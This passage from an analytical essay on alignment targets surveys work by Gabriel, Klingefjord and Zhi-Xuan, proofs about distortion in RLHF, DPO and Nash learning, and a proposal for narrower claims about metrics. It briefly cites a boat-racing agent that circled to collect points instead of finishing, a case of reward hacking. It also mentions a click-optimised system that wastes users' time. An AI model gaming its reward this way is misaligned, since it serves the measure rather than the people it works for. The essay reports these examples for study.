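| Instructions | What I tell it to do | Following them literally can defeat their purpose |
| Expressed intentions | What I mean it to do | I may be misinformed or mean harm |
| Revealed preferences | What my behavior suggests I prefer | People choose things that harm themselves or others, and people with few opportunities may learn to want little |
| Informed preferences | What I would want if rational and informed | I could still want something harmful |
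| Interests | What is best for me | Theft might be in my interest and still be wrong |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, according to a person or society | People disagree about the principles and about who should choose them |

Metrics fall in different rows. A unit test works much like a literal instruction. Gabriel's example of following an instruction literally is an agent trained to maximize its score in a boat-racing game, which circled to collect points and never finished the race. Click-through rates record revealed preferences. A radiologist's report is closer to a patient's interests, since patients benefit from an accurate diagnosis even if they can't judge the report. None of the metrics in the earlier table measures values in Gabriel's sense.

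Gabriel favors guiding AI by principles that combine several of these targets and, because people disagree about morality, choosing those principles through a fair process. A developer who picks a metric because it is available and easy to compute has not used such a process.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, reply that Gabriel defines values too vaguely for anyone to train a model on them. They define values as criteria that people use to make choices and that matter for more than practical reasons. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might check that it is open, which is a practical criterion, and that it suits an intimate conversation, which reflects a value.

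Klingefjord and colleagues tested the idea by having a chatbot interview a representative sample of 500 Americans about divisive questions, such as how to advise someone considering an abortion. Participants then judged which values were wiser in each situation, and 89% considered the final result fair. This suggests that developers can collect values in a usable form, though the researchers left training a model on those values to future work.

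They also argue that an alignment target should be legitimate, meaning that the people it affects endorse it, and auditable, meaning that people can inspect it. They consider ordinary RLHF weak on both counts, because a small group of paid workers makes the comparisons and it is hard to trace how any one comparison affects the model. A metric can be easier to audit, especially a unit test that anyone can read and rerun, but it is no more legitimate if the people affected had no say in choosing it.

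Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the target of alignment. They criticize four common assumptions: that people roughly maximize a utility function, that rational agents should do so, that aligning AI with one person means satisfying that person's preferences, and that aligning it with many people means satisfying their combined preferences. In their view, preferences are often incomplete, change over time and depend on deeper values.

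Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a survey that asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories. Most say yes. Their answers are some evidence of what users would enjoy, but they don't settle whether the model should generate the stories, because copyright holders also have a claim. The researchers propose aligning each AI system with standards for its role, such as those of a good assistant, and having the people affected agree on the standards. Human comparisons would then be evidence about those standards.

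This approach suits many metrics better than describing them as preferences does. Training a speech enhancer on UTMOS, for example, applies the standard that cleaned speech should sound natural. But a single metric usually covers only part of a role's standards, and the people who use the system may never have agreed to it.

Standards can also be vague or conflict with one another. Klingefjord and colleagues criticize written constitutions for AI because their principles allow many interpretations and don't settle which principle has priority in a given case. Standards for a good assistant could easily have the same problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept numerical rewards for narrow tasks in which people can readily weigh one consideration against another, such as travel planning or math homework. Their objection applies mainly to general-purpose assistants, since translation and speech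 enhancement are probably narrow enough too.

### How far real human comparisons can fall short

Replacing the metric with people wouldn't guarantee satisfied users either. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study users who disagree. Each user assigns every output a utility from 0 to 1 and chooses A over B with probability

σ(k × (utility of A − utility of B))

The number k determines how reliably users choose what they like more. Distortion is the highest average utility that any allowed model could achieve, divided by the average utility of the trained model, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

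(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

This holds even with an unlimited number of users. If users pick an output with a utility of 1 over one with a utility of 0 99% of the time, k is about 4.6 and the limit is 2.34. The trained model may then provide only 43% of the achievable average utility.

A population like the one in their proof shows why. About 10.5% of users give output A a utility of 1 and every other output 0. The other 89.5% give A 0 and every other output 0.05. The minority picks A 99% of the time, while the majority rejects it only 56% of the time, so A wins exactly half its comparisons. All other comparisons are also evenly split. With many outputs, a method can find A only by luck, although A's average utility is 0.105 and every other output's is 0.045.

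RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this analysis, have weaker guarantees. With no limit on KL divergence and the two outputs of each pair drawn independently, the methods' distortion can exceed 2.34 but not 5.5 at this value of k. With a KL limit, it can grow exponentially with k. The rewards fit the most common comparisons best. If these comparisons involve an output that the reference model rarely produces, the trained model has to choose among outputs whose rewards are less accurate.

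RLHF and DPO can have unlimited distortion when the two outputs in a pair aren't drawn independently. Pairing the best candidate with the worst breaks this independence, though the theorem doesn't show that this particular rule causes high distortion. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of outputs that no other allowed mix beats on average, guarantees a distortion of at most 2.34, the best possible guarantee.

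*The Sign Estimator* (2025) identifies a related problem in a simplified model, where RLHF gives less weight to users with clearer preferences because their choices are more predictable. A user who is split 50–50 on every pair counts about five times as much as one who is split 95–5.

These are worst-case results, and Gölz and colleagues consider 2.34 quite reasonable as a worst-case guarantee. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, show that a system can do much better if it knows which groups its users belong to. When nearly all members of a group share a favorite output and the KL limit allows the system to serve it, the group's distortion approaches 1. They tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. The worst-served group's average distortion was 1.28 with ordinary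 Nash learning and 1.08 with their method. The test was small, but both figures are far below the theoretical limit for typical values of k.

A metric trained on average human ratings could avoid some of this distortion. In the example with output A, the average ratings would be 0.105 for A and 0.045 for everything else, so an accurate metric would rank A first. Its labels would contain information that one comparison per user can't provide. This is an advantage for metrics such as UTMOS, but only if raters use the scale in the same way and resemble the eventual users. The labels still wouldn't record how much better A is, so the trade-offs between prompts that Whitfill and Slocum described would remain.

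### A narrower description

Developers could instead say that a model is "optimized for metric M, with agreement with people measured at A". For Li and colleagues' speech model, this becomes "optimized for UTMOS, and preferred to its predecessor in 63% of 600 listener votes". For the DPO stage of AgenticGen, it becomes "optimized for click-through rate, with no measured gain in quality". Readers can then see that the claim of human preference has better support for the speech model.

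"Agreement" can mean how often people agree with the metric's labels, which tests the training data, or how often they prefer the trained model's outputs to the starting model's, which tests the result. Developers should report both. In the example of the hidden flaw, people would agree with 90.5% of the original labels but almost never prefer the fully trained model's outputs.

Developers should also say who the judges were, what question they answered and which pairs were left out. If annotators are unanimous on 60% of pairs, and a metric matches them on 70% of those and 50% of the rest, its overall agreement is 62%. Reporting only the unanimous pairs would raise the reported figure to 70%.

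The narrower description is clumsy, and it applies only to the checkpoint that people tested. If it relies on an average, it can hide a minority for whom the model became worse. It doesn't suit every metric, because for code the pass rate on hidden tests matters more than whether people agree with the labels. It also doesn't establish whether giving people what they choose is good for them. A system optimized for clicks could show high agreement with viewers' choices and still waste their time.
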